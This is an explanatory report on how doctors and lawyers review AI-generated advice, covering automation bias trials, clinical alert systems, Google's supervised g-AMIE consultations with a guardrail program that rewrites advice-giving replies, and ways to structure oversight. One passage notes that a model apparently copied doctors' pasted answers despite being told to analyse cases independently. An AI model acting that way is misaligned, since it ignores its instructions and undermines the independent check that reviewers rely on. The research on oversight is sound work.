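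Doctors given sound advice scored 84.9% on average for their diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. The doctors' first choice of diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. Since the advice contained errors in only half of the second group's cases, the loss on those cases was presumably about twice the average loss.

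The trial had no group without a model, so it can't show whether the doctors with flawed advice did worse than they would have alone. A tool that is wrong half the time would also be unusual. But ignorance of AI is unlikely to explain the results, because the doctors had all just had more training in it than most hospitals provide.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues that found a larger effect. The researchers showed 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. The most experienced did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

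How a model presents its advice also seems to affect whether professionals catch its mistakes. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases from a short description and a scan. Some had no help, and others saw GPT-4's answer as a single diagnosis, as a ranked list of five, or with step-by-step reasoning. When the model was wrong, radiologists repeated its mistake about 25% to 31% of the time if they saw a single diagnosis, and about 30% of the time if they saw step-by-step reasoning. Those who saw the ranked list gave the model's wrong first choice in 63% to 80% of cases.

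That is an awkward result for the FDA, which favors a list of options over a single answer in its test for decision-support software. But it rests on very few cases. The model's top answer was wrong in seven of the 20 cases in the list format and four in the step-by-step format, and these were not all the same cases. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning did best overall, scoring 12.2 points above those with no help. The advantage was not significant among the cases where the model was right in all three formats or wrong in all three.

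A doctor may make the same mistake as a model without copying it, because difficult cases can mislead both. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) measured how often doctors' mistakes matched an AI assistant's in 260 spoken consultations between 13 Spanish family doctors and simulated patients. The assistant generated suggestions in every consultation, but the doctors could see them in only some. When the assistant was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched its mistake in 55.8% of consultations with the suggestions visible and in 38.8% with them hidden.

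Most of the agreement with wrong advice would therefore have happened anyway. The remaining 17 points might be automation bias, but with so few consultations they could also be chance. Overall, the assistant helped: the right diagnosis was among the doctor's top three in 74.6% of consultations with it and 62.3% without. (The assistant's manufacturer is among the authors' affiliations, and the doctors without it could not look anything up.)

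### When the advice is right

Trials that plant errors measure how often doctors accept bad advice, but not how often they reject good advice. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) recorded both. In the study, 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They then saw an answer from CORA, a system that searches guidelines and textbooks and uses a language model to write a response with citations. After judging whether each cited passage supported CORA's answer, the doctors could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

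The published counts give the values for the formula. The model was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, so p was 12.5%. The doctors reached the right answer in 31 of those 92, a detection rate of 34%. They ended up wrong in 67 of the 644 decisions where the model was right, an override rate of about 10%. In nearly all of those 67, the doctor had started with a wrong answer and did not adopt the model's right one.

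The final error rate was 17.4%, compared with 29.2% for the doctors alone and 12.5% for the model alone. The model's help therefore made the doctors more accurate, but their review made the final answers less accurate than the model's own. These were exam questions, and the researchers used only those for which the system had classified its retrieved material as sufficient, so the figures don't show what would happen with patients.

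The citations had a mixed effect. Doctors who had been wrong adopted the model's correct answer 77% of the time when they thought a citation supported it, compared with 34% when they saw no support. But when the model was wrong, doctors who had been right kept their own answer in only 8 of 23 cases when they thought a citation supported the model, compared with 23 of 25 when they saw no support.

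These numbers are small, and the researchers did not control which citations looked convincing. Still, the finding is evidence against the idea that showing sources makes advice checkable, because these doctors had read the passages with the relevant sentences highlighted. A passage about the right disease and drug can appear to support a claim without establishing it.

Earlier trials had suggested that doctors leave good advice unused. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, compared doctors who could use GPT-4 with doctors who had only conventional resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that, among the 50 participants, the median score was 76% for doctors with the model and 74% for those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher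 than the doctors without it.

Later trials are more favourable to doctors working with a model. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises one in which doctors with GPT-4 made better decisions about managing patients, though they took longer. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tested a model that gave either the first opinion or the second. Doctors in both groups diagnosed more accurately than doctors with conventional resources. But doctors with the model did not clearly outperform the model alone in either trial. A review of 52 clinical studies, quoted in Medical Economics, reached a similar conclusion about doctors and medical AI generally.

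One likely reason is algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust an algorithm's advice even after being told that it is more accurate. Medical Economics reports that about three-quarters of studies find this aversion and that it is strongest among highly trained experts. In a study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays, described in *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, the AI was more accurate than 78% of them by one common measure, but access to it did not improve their average accuracy because they gave its output too little weight.

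### Warnings during real visits

Written cases can't show what happens in a busy clinic. Some of the best evidence from real visits comes from Penda Health, a company that runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of the clinicians there are clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and a year's internship. At Penda, the clinician decides and the model reviews, which is the reverse of the usual order.

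The company's tool, AI Consult, used GPT-4o to check the electronic record as the clinician filled it in. A green mark meant no concerns, and a yellow bell marked an optional comment. A red alert appeared on top of the record, and the clinician had to acknowledge it but could still leave the decision unchanged.

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits after Penda gave the tool to about half its clinicians. Outside doctors, who did not know which clinicians had it, graded the notes from a random sample of visits. In the main period of the study, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. OpenAI funded the study, selected the graders and employed several of the authors.

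The tool had much less effect at first. In the opening weeks, 35% to 40% of visits had an unresolved red alert, both among clinicians who could see the alerts and among colleagues for whom the software recorded alerts without showing them. Penda then made the software faster, appointed a "peer champion" at each clinic, coached individuals, and showed clinicians how they ranked against others. The share of visits with an unresolved alert fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the rest.

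The study also gives a rough idea of what the model missed. Graders found a treatment error in about a third of the visits that ended with a green mark for treatment, and a diagnostic error in about a fifth of those that ended with a green mark for diagnosis. These figures are imprecise because the graders often disagreed about whether a note contained an error. But a clinician who took green to mean that nothing was wrong would often have been mistaken, and most experiments don't test this kind of error of omission.

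Fewer errors in the notes did not lead to a clear benefit for patients. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of the tool with 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms or needing emergency care. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinicians and clinics, the estimate favoured the tool, but not by enough to rule out chance.

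The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. The clinicians with the tool did write better notes, with more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans. They received no extra incentives to follow the alerts, unlike the clinicians in the earlier study.

A panel of Kenyan family doctors also reviewed 1,000 of the trial's red alerts. They judged 92% of the advice to be definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and only 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of these visits, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel thought the clinician's response was unjustified in 72% of the visits. If the panel was right, most of the alerts' potential benefit was lost because of how clinicians responded to them.

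Clinicians also accepted harmful advice from an earlier version of the tool, which they had to open themselves. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), doctors reviewed 1,469 records from 2024 and found harmful recommendations in 115. The clinicians kept the harmful advice out of their final notes in 48 of these cases, adopted part of it in 42 and adopted all of it in 25. That is a detection rate of about 42%, close to the one in the second invented case. Follow-up found no patient who had come to harm as a result.

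The clinicians were worse at using the tool to correct their own mistakes. The reviewers judged that the tool reduced a risk in the clinician's own first notes in 118 visits and failed to reduce one in 548. The same group of clinicians also accepted most of the tool's harmful advice.

### Why the results conflict

Some of these studies suggest that doctors trust AI too much, and others that they trust it too little. How often the AI was wrong partly explains the difference. When researchers plant errors in 30% or 50% of cases, doctors have many more chances to accept bad advice than they would with a strong system. In a trial of AI for lung pathology, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the system was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations (2.3%), and pathologists became less accurate after seeing its output in only 32 (0.6%). This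 low rate of harm doesn't show that the pathologists were good at spotting errors, because the system made so few.

Whether professionals catch a model's mistakes also depends on the task. A radiologist rating a mammogram has to make a fine visual judgment and can't look up the answer, so a confident suggestion may be hard to resist. A doctor checking a known drug interaction can consult the label. Some tools also mainly supply information rather than a verdict. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, a chatbot prepared patients' cases before they saw a specialist. The specialists' notes did not differ detectably from those of colleagues who worked without the chatbot. This is evidence against copying, but it is also consistent with specialists barely reading the chatbot's reports.

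In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. In 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%), wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgment about whether the percentage was above or below 25%. The advice corrected only 29 wrong judgments, so on this measure it did more harm than good. Time pressure didn't change how often wrong advice misled the experts, but it seemed to make the resulting estimates further off. This only partly supports the common view, shared by the FDA, that urgency makes automation bias worse.

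Training could improve review, depending on what it teaches. Qazi and colleagues' participants had learned to evaluate output critically and still accepted many of the planted errors, although the study had no untrained group for comparison, so the effect of the training is unknown. Penda's coaching instead encouraged clinicians to act on alerts. That makes sense when more than 90% of the alerts are sound, but it could do harm if the model got worse, because clinicians who had learned to clear their red alerts might also clear the bad ones.

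### Lawyers

There is less evidence on lawyers, and it comes mostly from law students. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reports the first randomised trial, which used GPT-4. Students who used it worked much faster, but the quality of their legal analysis improved only slightly and inconsistently.

Newer tools did better. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) tested o1-preview, an early "reasoning" model from OpenAI, and Vincent AI, a legal research product that retrieves real sources. According to Michigan Law (2025), 127 students from two universities each completed six tasks, such as drafting a contract or writing to a client. They did two tasks without AI and two with each tool. Both tools improved the quality of the work and significantly raised productivity in five of the six tasks, by 50% to 130%.

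Higher-quality work did not necessarily contain fewer errors. With o1-preview, the students' analysis was deeper but included some hallucinations. With Vincent AI, they produced about as many hallucinations as they did without AI. A grader can give a high mark to a persuasive letter that cites one invented case, but a judge who finds that case won't excuse it because the rest of the letter is good. Trials that report only quality scores can therefore miss the errors most likely to get a lawyer sanctioned.

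The most recent trial comes closer to testing a lawyer's judgment. In *Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning*, Bednar, Cleveland and colleagues (2026) gave about 100 law students four tasks. The students wrote a memo summarising the law from a packet of materials, took a closed-book test on that law, wrote a second memo applying it to a set of facts, and then revised the second memo. One group used AI for the first and last tasks, and the other used it only for the last.

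The AI group finished their first memos faster, and the memos were 50% to 70% better, according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*. These students did no worse on the closed-book test, although the researchers had predicted that they would understand the law less well. They also wrote better second memos than the other group, even though neither group had AI for that task. Perhaps a good summary of the law gave them a better starting point.

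When students revised their second memos with AI, weak memos improved, while the strongest tended to get worse. The better students may have accepted changes they should have rejected, which would be automation bias. Alternatively, some of the strongest memos may have been marked too high by chance, and those marks would tend to fall on a second grading regardless of the revisions. The trial cannot distinguish between these explanations because it had no group that revised without AI.

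Nobody seems to have published a trial in which practising lawyers check a model's draft for planted errors. It wouldn't be hard to give litigators a brief that cites real cases, some of which don't support the argument, and count how many of the bad citations they catch and how many sound ones they delete. Without such a trial, there is no good estimate of the detection rate or the override rate in law, the profession whose rules rely most explicitly on verification. The sanctions cases show that some lawyers don't check at all, which is a different failure from checking and missing the error.

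### Does relying on a model erode skill?

Review works only if the reviewer could have done the task, and people may get worse at tasks they hand over. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology, studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen. In colonoscopies performed without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards.

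A fall of six percentage points would matter for patients, but the study was observational and can't show that the AI caused it. The patients or the workload may have changed between the two periods. The result also may not carry over to language models, because the study covered a single procedure that depends on watching a moving image. Spotting a growth on a screen is quite different from noticing that a deadline does not apply to a client.

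Other studies suggest that users learn from the model. At Penda, the share of visits in which the model's first check raised a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who could see the alerts, and stayed between 45% and 50% among those who couldn't. The clinicians who saw the alerts seem to have learned what triggers them. Some of the drop may come from better care and some just from fuller notes.

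For lawyers, the trial results conflict. In Bloomberg Law's *University of Texas Law Alters AI Policy to Stop Skills Loss* (2026), the Stanford law professor Julian Nyarko contrasts the Minnesota results with a Cornell study, in which students who used AI on a first task did worse on later ones and gave up sooner. How people use the AI probably matters. A student who uses a model to organise a packet of cases still has to think about the cases, while one who copies an answer doesn't. The Minnesota trial covered only one sequence of tasks, so it can't show how ten years of practice with a model would affect a lawyer who never learned to work without one.

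Gradual loss of skill would be hard to notice in ordinary work. As long as the model is usually right, the professional's results look good, and a falling detection rate shows only when the model makes a mistake. The Polish researchers could measure a change because doctors at those centres still did some colonoscopies without the AI. A clinic or law firm that uses a model for everything has no such comparison.

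## How can review be arranged so that the professional really decides?

The number of model errors a professional catches depends partly on what the screen shows, when the model's answer appears, and what the professional can change. The hospital, firm or developer usually decides these things in advance. A doctor who can only approve or refuse a finished prescription has much less influence than one who can question the patient and choose another drug, though both count as humans in the loop.

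### Three degrees of influence

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) classifies ways of arranging human review using the oracle machine, an idea from computer science. An oracle machine is a program that can pause, send a question to an outside source (the "oracle") and continue with the answer. Here the human is the oracle. The classification depends on how many real questions the program sends, where a question is real only if different answers can lead to different results.

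In trivial monitoring, the human answers no real questions and can stop the program but can't otherwise change the output, which depends only on the input (a "total function"). In endpoint action, the program does its work, then the human answers one real question, and that answer becomes the output (a "many-one reduction"). In involved interaction, the human answers several real questions, and the program does more work after each answer (a "Turing reduction").

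| Arrangement | What the human can do | Example with an antibiotic | How it tends to fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trivial monitoring | Let the output through or stop it | Approve or refuse the drug the model picked | Tiredness, automation bias, or reluctance to stop the process |
| Endpoint action | Make one choice after the model has finished | Pick from the model's list of drugs | A confusing or incomplete display, too little time, and no later check on a bad choice |
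| Involved interaction | Change the result at several points | Correct the medicine list, rule out a drug, then ask for new options | Unclear roles, biases that build up, and many exchanges that change little |

An arrangement can also shift from one row to another in practice. EU data protection law restricts decisions that a machine makes alone, and a court applied that law to SCHUFA, a German company that supplied credit scores to lenders, who formally made the decisions. Chiodo and colleagues read the case as one in which endpoint action had become trivial monitoring. The same happens in a clinic if doctors can rewrite a model's plan but never have time to.

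One example of trivial monitoring is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes, and the operator's only job was to watch and take over if necessary. The software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the crash but kept misclassifying her, and it warned the operator only 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator was looking down, allegedly at a phone. Even an attentive person could have done little in that time, yet the operator was held legally liable and Uber was not.

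Chiodo and colleagues want the law to push developers towards involved interaction because it gives the human the most power to change the result. Their argument is almost entirely theoretical. The number of questions is also only a rough guide to the human's influence. They acknowledge that twenty yes-or-no questions can be formally equivalent to one choice from a list of about a million options (2 to the power of 20), although a person could manage only the questions. Twenty questions about a patient's symptoms also wouldn't help if none of them concerned other medicines.

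They also argue that involved interaction unavoidably mixes human and machine contributions so closely that nobody can easily tell which one caused an error, although the record of questions and answers helps to explain the outcome. With endpoint action, it is clear who approved the output but not how the software reached it.

The trade-off probably matters less for licensed professionals than for other users. A lawyer who signs a brief is responsible to the court for it, however many exchanges with the model produced it. The difficulty of separating the lawyer's contribution from the model's matters more when the lawyer tries to recover money from the developer. For such cases, Chiodo and colleagues suggest borrowing from English asbestos litigation. Courts there divided liability among employers according to how long each had exposed the worker, though nobody could prove whose asbestos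 had caused the disease. A simpler, partial remedy is for the professional to record a view before seeing the model's output, so that at least the starting points are clear.

### Google's test of asynchronous oversight

In asynchronous oversight, the model talks to the patient first, and a professional reviews the case later, before the patient gets any advice. The best-known test is a Google study by Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*. Their system, g-AMIE, ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash and worked in five steps:

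1. The model interviews the patient by text about symptoms, medical history and medicines.
2. It forms a list of possible diagnoses, which it doesn't reveal, and asks further questions to narrow them down.
3. It summarises what it has heard, asks the patient to correct it, and explains that a doctor will review the conversation.
4. It drafts a medical note, with a diagnosis and plan, and a message to the patient.
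5. A doctor reads the draft beside the full transcript, edits it, and either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

During the interview, the model must not give individual advice, meaning a diagnosis or recommendation tailored to the patient. The model might break this rule when a worried patient asks whether they could have cancer, so a separate "guardrail" program checks every reply and rewrites any that contains advice.

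Trained actors played patients in 60 scripted scenarios. Each scenario ran three times: with g-AMIE, with one of 20 primary care doctors early in their careers, and with one of 20 nurse practitioners or physician assistants (clinicians who often work under a doctor's supervision). The human groups followed the same ban on advice as g-AMIE and wrote the same kind of note. Twenty doctors with more experience then reviewed the drafts without knowing who or what had produced them, and another 19 doctors rated the results.

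| Measure | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career doctors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consultations without individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Leading diagnosis correct (automated rating) | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Message to patient accepted, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Favourable rating of the overall result after review | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

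The model did well, but the human groups were doing an unfamiliar job. Doctors learn to connect questions to a diagnosis and usually tell the patient what they think, so a ban on telling the patient may have disrupted their work. Vedadi and colleagues, all Google employees, warn against treating the results as a measure of how these clinicians perform in practice.

The reviewers' edits improved the diagnoses in only 4 of the 60 g-AMIE cases and made them worse in 13. The edits improved follow-up plans but tended to make the choice of tests worse. This fits the review formula, since the model was strong. The result may also be partly an artefact, because the best drafts had little room to improve and the raters may have valued different things from the reviewers. Neither group had a real clinic's tests or procedures in mind, and the reviewers had no specific training for the task.

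Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 40% less time than a full consultation by text had taken in an earlier study. In interviews, reviewers described the work as demanding, partly because the model's notes were long. They also wanted more ways to contact the patient or escalate the case. Because the interview was already finished, they could use the transcript to catch omissions in the note but couldn't learn anything the patient hadn't mentioned.

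A study with patient actors can't show whether the arrangement is safe. An actor knows the script, answers in full and has no reason to hide an embarrassing symptom or give up halfway. The scripts had known answers and covered only 60 situations. Nobody could be harmed or come back a week later with a complication, so the study shows how raters judged the advice but not what would happen to patients who followed it.

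### Studies with real patients

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer version of AMIE with real patients at a Boston clinic. AMIE interviewed 100 patients up to five days before an urgent care appointment. The researchers excluded two others during the chat because each wanted to discuss something other than the recorded reason for the visit, and the new topic fell outside the study's rules.

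A doctor watched every conversation live, rather than reviewing it asynchronously, and could stop it if the patient was at risk or distressed, if the chat might cause clinical harm, or if the patient asked. The model also told patients about possible diagnoses, which g-AMIE is not allowed to do. No supervisor stopped a conversation, but supervisors stepped in three times to clarify or correct something, once because the model had described a past operation as upcoming.

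The model listed the final diagnosis in 88 of 98 cases and ranked it first in 55. Raters who didn't know the source found the model's treatment plans about as safe and appropriate as those of the patients' own clinicians, but less practical and less cost-effective. This matters for sign-off because a plan can be medically sound and still not suit the patient or the clinic.

The clinicians were supposed to read the transcript or summary before the appointment, but in 16 of 60 completed surveys, they said they hadn't had the chance. The main reason was that the system was not connected to the clinic's records, so research staff had to store each transcript and email it. A missed transcript mattered less here because the clinician still met the patient, whereas under asynchronous oversight the transcript may be nearly all the reviewer has.

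The study had 100 patients and no comparison group, so it could show that the arrangement was workable but not that it was safe. Even with no stops in 100 conversations, the true rate of stops could still be about 3%. The patients also had to be fluent in English and have a computer, and clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies.

In February, Google announced a larger, nationwide randomised study with Included Health, a telemedicine company, according to the American Hospital Association's *Google, Health Systems Collaborate on Evidence-Based AI* (2026). Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* describes it as ongoing. There seems to be no published trial yet in which doctors review g-AMIE's drafts for real patients.

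### Measures that might improve review

Trial evidence is mixed on whether forming one's own view first protects against automation bias. Everett and colleagues randomly assigned 70 doctors to see the model's diagnosis either before or after giving their own. Doctors who saw the model's answer first scored 85%, and those who answered first scored 82%, a difference that could easily be chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the group that saw the model's answer first scored 8.9 points higher.

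An independent view may still be useful despite this result. The model was usually right, so following it early would tend to raise the score, and the researchers planted no errors. When doctors answered first, they pasted their answers into the chat with the case, and the model unexpectedly seems to have copied from them, though it had been told to analyse the case independently. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor had gone first, compared with 3% when the model had.

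In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested 21 versions of eight models on 61 published cases. When they added a clinician's reasoning that lacked the correct diagnosis, the models listed that diagnosis 5.4 percentage points less often on average. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o and close to zero for some newer models. Many models also repeated harmful suggestions. Telling the model that the clinician was uncertain recovered some of the lost accuracy.

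The practical lesson is to write down a view but not show it to the model until the model has answered. A lawyer should likewise ask which deadlines might apply, not whether three years is right. (An independent first reading may help in court too, since mock jurors were more lenient towards a radiologist who had read the scan before seeing the AI's result.)

Steps that make people think before they accept a suggestion don't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises research in which such steps reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did, at least in one-off decisions. But it also cites an experiment with 373 participants on predicting violence by psychiatric patients, in which three such steps failed. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that people often find the most effective versions frustrating, so a busy professional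 who is asked for a written answer may well type anything to get past the step.

Showing sources beside each claim helps when checking the claim is easier than working out the answer. *AI Watchdog* reports that, across five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced overreliance only under that condition. A drug label that names warfarin meets the condition because the clinician can read the warning in seconds. Checking a legal argument against ten long judgments may be no easier than working out the answer. In the dermatology trial, doctors often followed wrong advice when a citation seemed to support it. A useful display would therefore show the passage that settles the point, with enough surrounding text to reveal an exception.

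The evidence for showing uncertainty is more encouraging. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and planted serious errors in the advice for three. Their paper, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, reports that doctors who also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each case scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

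The ratings came from three other models from different families. These models may be better at spotting errors planted by a researcher than errors a model makes naturally, because models can share misconceptions. The trial also can't show which part of the display helped. In ordinary use, a green light on a wrong answer could make doctors less careful than no light would.

Two readers catch more errors than one if they work independently. If each catches 40% of the errors, both miss only 36% (0.6 × 0.6), so together they catch 64%. But a chart summary that leaves out warfarin will mislead two doctors as easily as one, so the second reader should work from a different source. Vedadi and colleagues cite radiology research in which extra readers improved accuracy but considerably increased the mental effort.

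Mandatory escalation sends certain cases to a human whatever the model recommends. In India, ASHABot answers health workers' questions and passes those it can't answer to nurse-midwives, who vote on a reply. This works only if the system detects that it can't answer. In the New York case, the question looked like an ordinary one about a deadline and contained nothing to trigger escalation. A rule that relies on outside records is safer. For example, a pharmacy record of warfarin or a property record naming the city should trigger a human check even if the model's answer seems confident.

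The evidence for limiting cases per reviewer is mostly indirect. *SimClinician* (2025) cites research in which doctors under mental strain were more likely to reject an algorithm's advice, which sometimes harmed the patient. Strain can therefore make people reject good advice as well as accept bad advice. If review takes 40% less time than a consultation, as in the Google study, a doctor who could hold 12 text consultations in a session could review about 20 cases, which is a starting point for a limit. If a clinic assigns 40, the doctor has half as much time for each review as in the study.

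### What the deployer must supply

Most of these measures fail without support from the deployer (the hospital, clinic or law firm), which controls much of what effective oversight requires. Chiodo and colleagues cite four conditions for effective oversight: the overseer must understand the system, have the self-control to act on their own judgment, have the power to intervene, and share the aims of the oversight.

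The schedule has to include time for review. An instruction to "review carefully" means little if the next case opens automatically after two minutes. The deployer can time a sample of thorough reviews, use the results to set a daily limit on cases, and lower that limit when cases get harder or notes get longer. It also has to deliver the material before the professional decides, which the Boston clinic did only some of the time.

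Training should use the actual tool and include mistakes it really makes. A general course on AI did not stop the doctors in Qazi's earlier trial from accepting many planted errors. Reviewers could practise on past cases, some where the tool's output was correct and some where it was not, and see afterwards what they missed and what they wrongly changed. Practising only on bad output would teach them to reject too much.

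Authority to override a model means little if doing so carries a penalty. The penalty can be as small as the extra paperwork that the FSMB's duties require of a doctor who disagrees, or it can be a manager asking why one doctor disagrees with the model more often than colleagues do. A deployer could ask reviewers for one line of reasoning whether they agree or disagree, and look into unusually high agreement as well as unusually low agreement. It shouldn't pay or rank reviewers by the number of cases they approve.

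The deployer can use error data to tell whether review is working. A count of overrides isn't enough, because it leaves out every mistake the reviewer accepted. The deployer could have a second professional check a random sample of accepted outputs against the original sources. It could also plant known errors and measure how many the reviewers catch, as airports do when they insert images of weapons into baggage scans. A clinic that did this would need a reliable way to remove the planted errors before they reached a patient.

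One named person should be responsible for each decision. If the rule says only that "the clinical team reviews the draft", three people could each assume that another has checked the medicines. The named person should be on duty and have access to the necessary sources, and the deployer should name a substitute for absences.

### Who checks what

In the invented New York case, suppose the firm uses a model to list possible deadlines and draft the notice to the city. It could divide the work like this, with real names in place of the job titles:

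| When | Who | What they check or decide | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before using the model | Junior lawyer | Where and when the client fell, and who owns the building | The client's account, photographs and the city's property records |
| After the model lists the deadlines | Junior lawyer | Whether each deadline is current and covers this owner | The limitation statute and section 50-e of the General Municipal Law, which sets the 90-day notice rule |
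| The same day | Supervising partner | Whether to serve the notice now | The property record and the statute, not the model's summary |
| Before service | Supervising partner | The date, place and cause of the fall in the draft notice | The client's account and photographs |
| After service, within the 90 days | Paralegal | That the city received the notice and that the lawsuit's deadline is in the calendar | Proof of service and the partner's written decision |

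The ownership check comes first because ownership was the missing fact. The partner looks at the two documents the decision depends on but doesn't repeat the junior's research.

For the patient with a urinary infection, suppose the clinic uses an arrangement like Google's, in which the model takes the history and drafts a plan:

| When | Who | What they check or decide | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
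| Before the doctor opens the case | Pharmacist | All current medicines, including any the patient did not mention | Pharmacy dispensing records and, if they conflict with the transcript, a call to the patient |
| Before reading the draft plan | Doctor | Symptoms, allergies and a provisional treatment, written down | The transcript and the pharmacist's list |
| After reading the draft plan | Doctor | Which antibiotic to prescribe, and whether to speak to the patient first | The drug's label, an interaction database and recent kidney tests |
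| Before the message goes out | Doctor | The drug, dose and warning signs in the message | The final prescription |
| A few days later | Nurse | Whether symptoms have cleared, and the INR if the doctor ordered one | A call to the patient and the laboratory result |

The pharmacist and the doctor start from different records, so one incomplete summary shouldn't mislead both. The clinic would also require a clinician to call any patient on a blood thinner before a new prescription, even if the draft looks fine. If the doctor ignores the pharmacist's warning, the record will show who made that decision and what they knew.

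### Checking according to risk

One objection is that this much review uses up the time the model was bought to save. If a clinic adds a pharmacist, a written first opinion and a follow-up call, an ordinary appointment might have been quicker.

Some measures add little time. In Everett's trial, where cases took roughly eleven minutes on average, doctors who gave their own answer first took about a minute longer per case. Among those who followed the instructions exactly, the gap was about a minute and a half. Other measures can vary with risk, meaning how bad an error would be, how hard it would be to reverse, and how likely anyone is to notice it in time.

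Suppose a clinic handles 100 drafts a day and a full check takes six minutes. Fully checking every draft would take ten hours. If 15 drafts involve high-risk drugs or worrying symptoms, the clinic could fully check those and 10 others chosen at random, then spend one minute on each of the remaining 75. That would take three and three-quarter hours. The random checks are the clinic's best way to find out whether its "routine" cases contain serious errors.

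Utah's prescription trial reduces checking as the system handles more requests. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) explains that doctors review each of the first 250 requests in a group of medicines before the renewal is sent, and the next 1,000 afterwards. After that, the system refers a request to a clinician only when its own rules require it. But even 250 reviews without an error would be compatible with a true error rate of 1.2%. A fixed number of reviews is therefore a weak reason to stop checking every request unless the state also sets a maximum error rate and keeps checking a sample.

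Varying the checks also shifts some of the risk to how the cases are sorted. The New York client's question about how long they had to sue would look routine in almost any sorting system without information about who owned the building. A firm that wants to save time on routine deadlines therefore has to look up the owner before classifying a deadline as routine.

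## Who should read, keep and disclose the conversation with the model?

A professional who reviews a model's work often sees only its last answer or a summary of the conversation. Reviewers have good reason to read the full dialogue history (all prompts, replies, corrections and attached files), which may show that the patient later corrected a fact or that the model changed an answer because somebody objected to it. But keeping the history also carries risks, since it contains private information and an opponent in a lawsuit may be able to obtain it.

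### How answers go wrong over many turns

Most tests of language models supply all the facts at once, whereas clients and patients supply them over several messages. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split 600 tasks, such as writing computer code or solving a school maths problem, into pieces that a simulated user revealed one at a time. The 15 models they tested performed 39% worse on average than when they received the whole task at the start. When the researchers put the same pieces together in one message, the models kept about 95% of their original performance, so the rewording involved in splitting the tasks explains little of the loss.

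When the models received the facts over several turns, their best attempts got only somewhat worse, but the gap between good and bad attempts at the same task more than doubled. The models tended to answer before they had all the facts and then build on their own early mistakes. They also neglected the middle turns in favor of the first and last. Restating all the facts at the end raised GPT-4o's score from 59% to 77%, compared with 93% when it had everything at the start.

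None of these tasks was legal or medical, and the models are now old. Training can also recover much of the lost performance. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports that training raised a small Llama model's score on the same kind of test from 45% to 72%.

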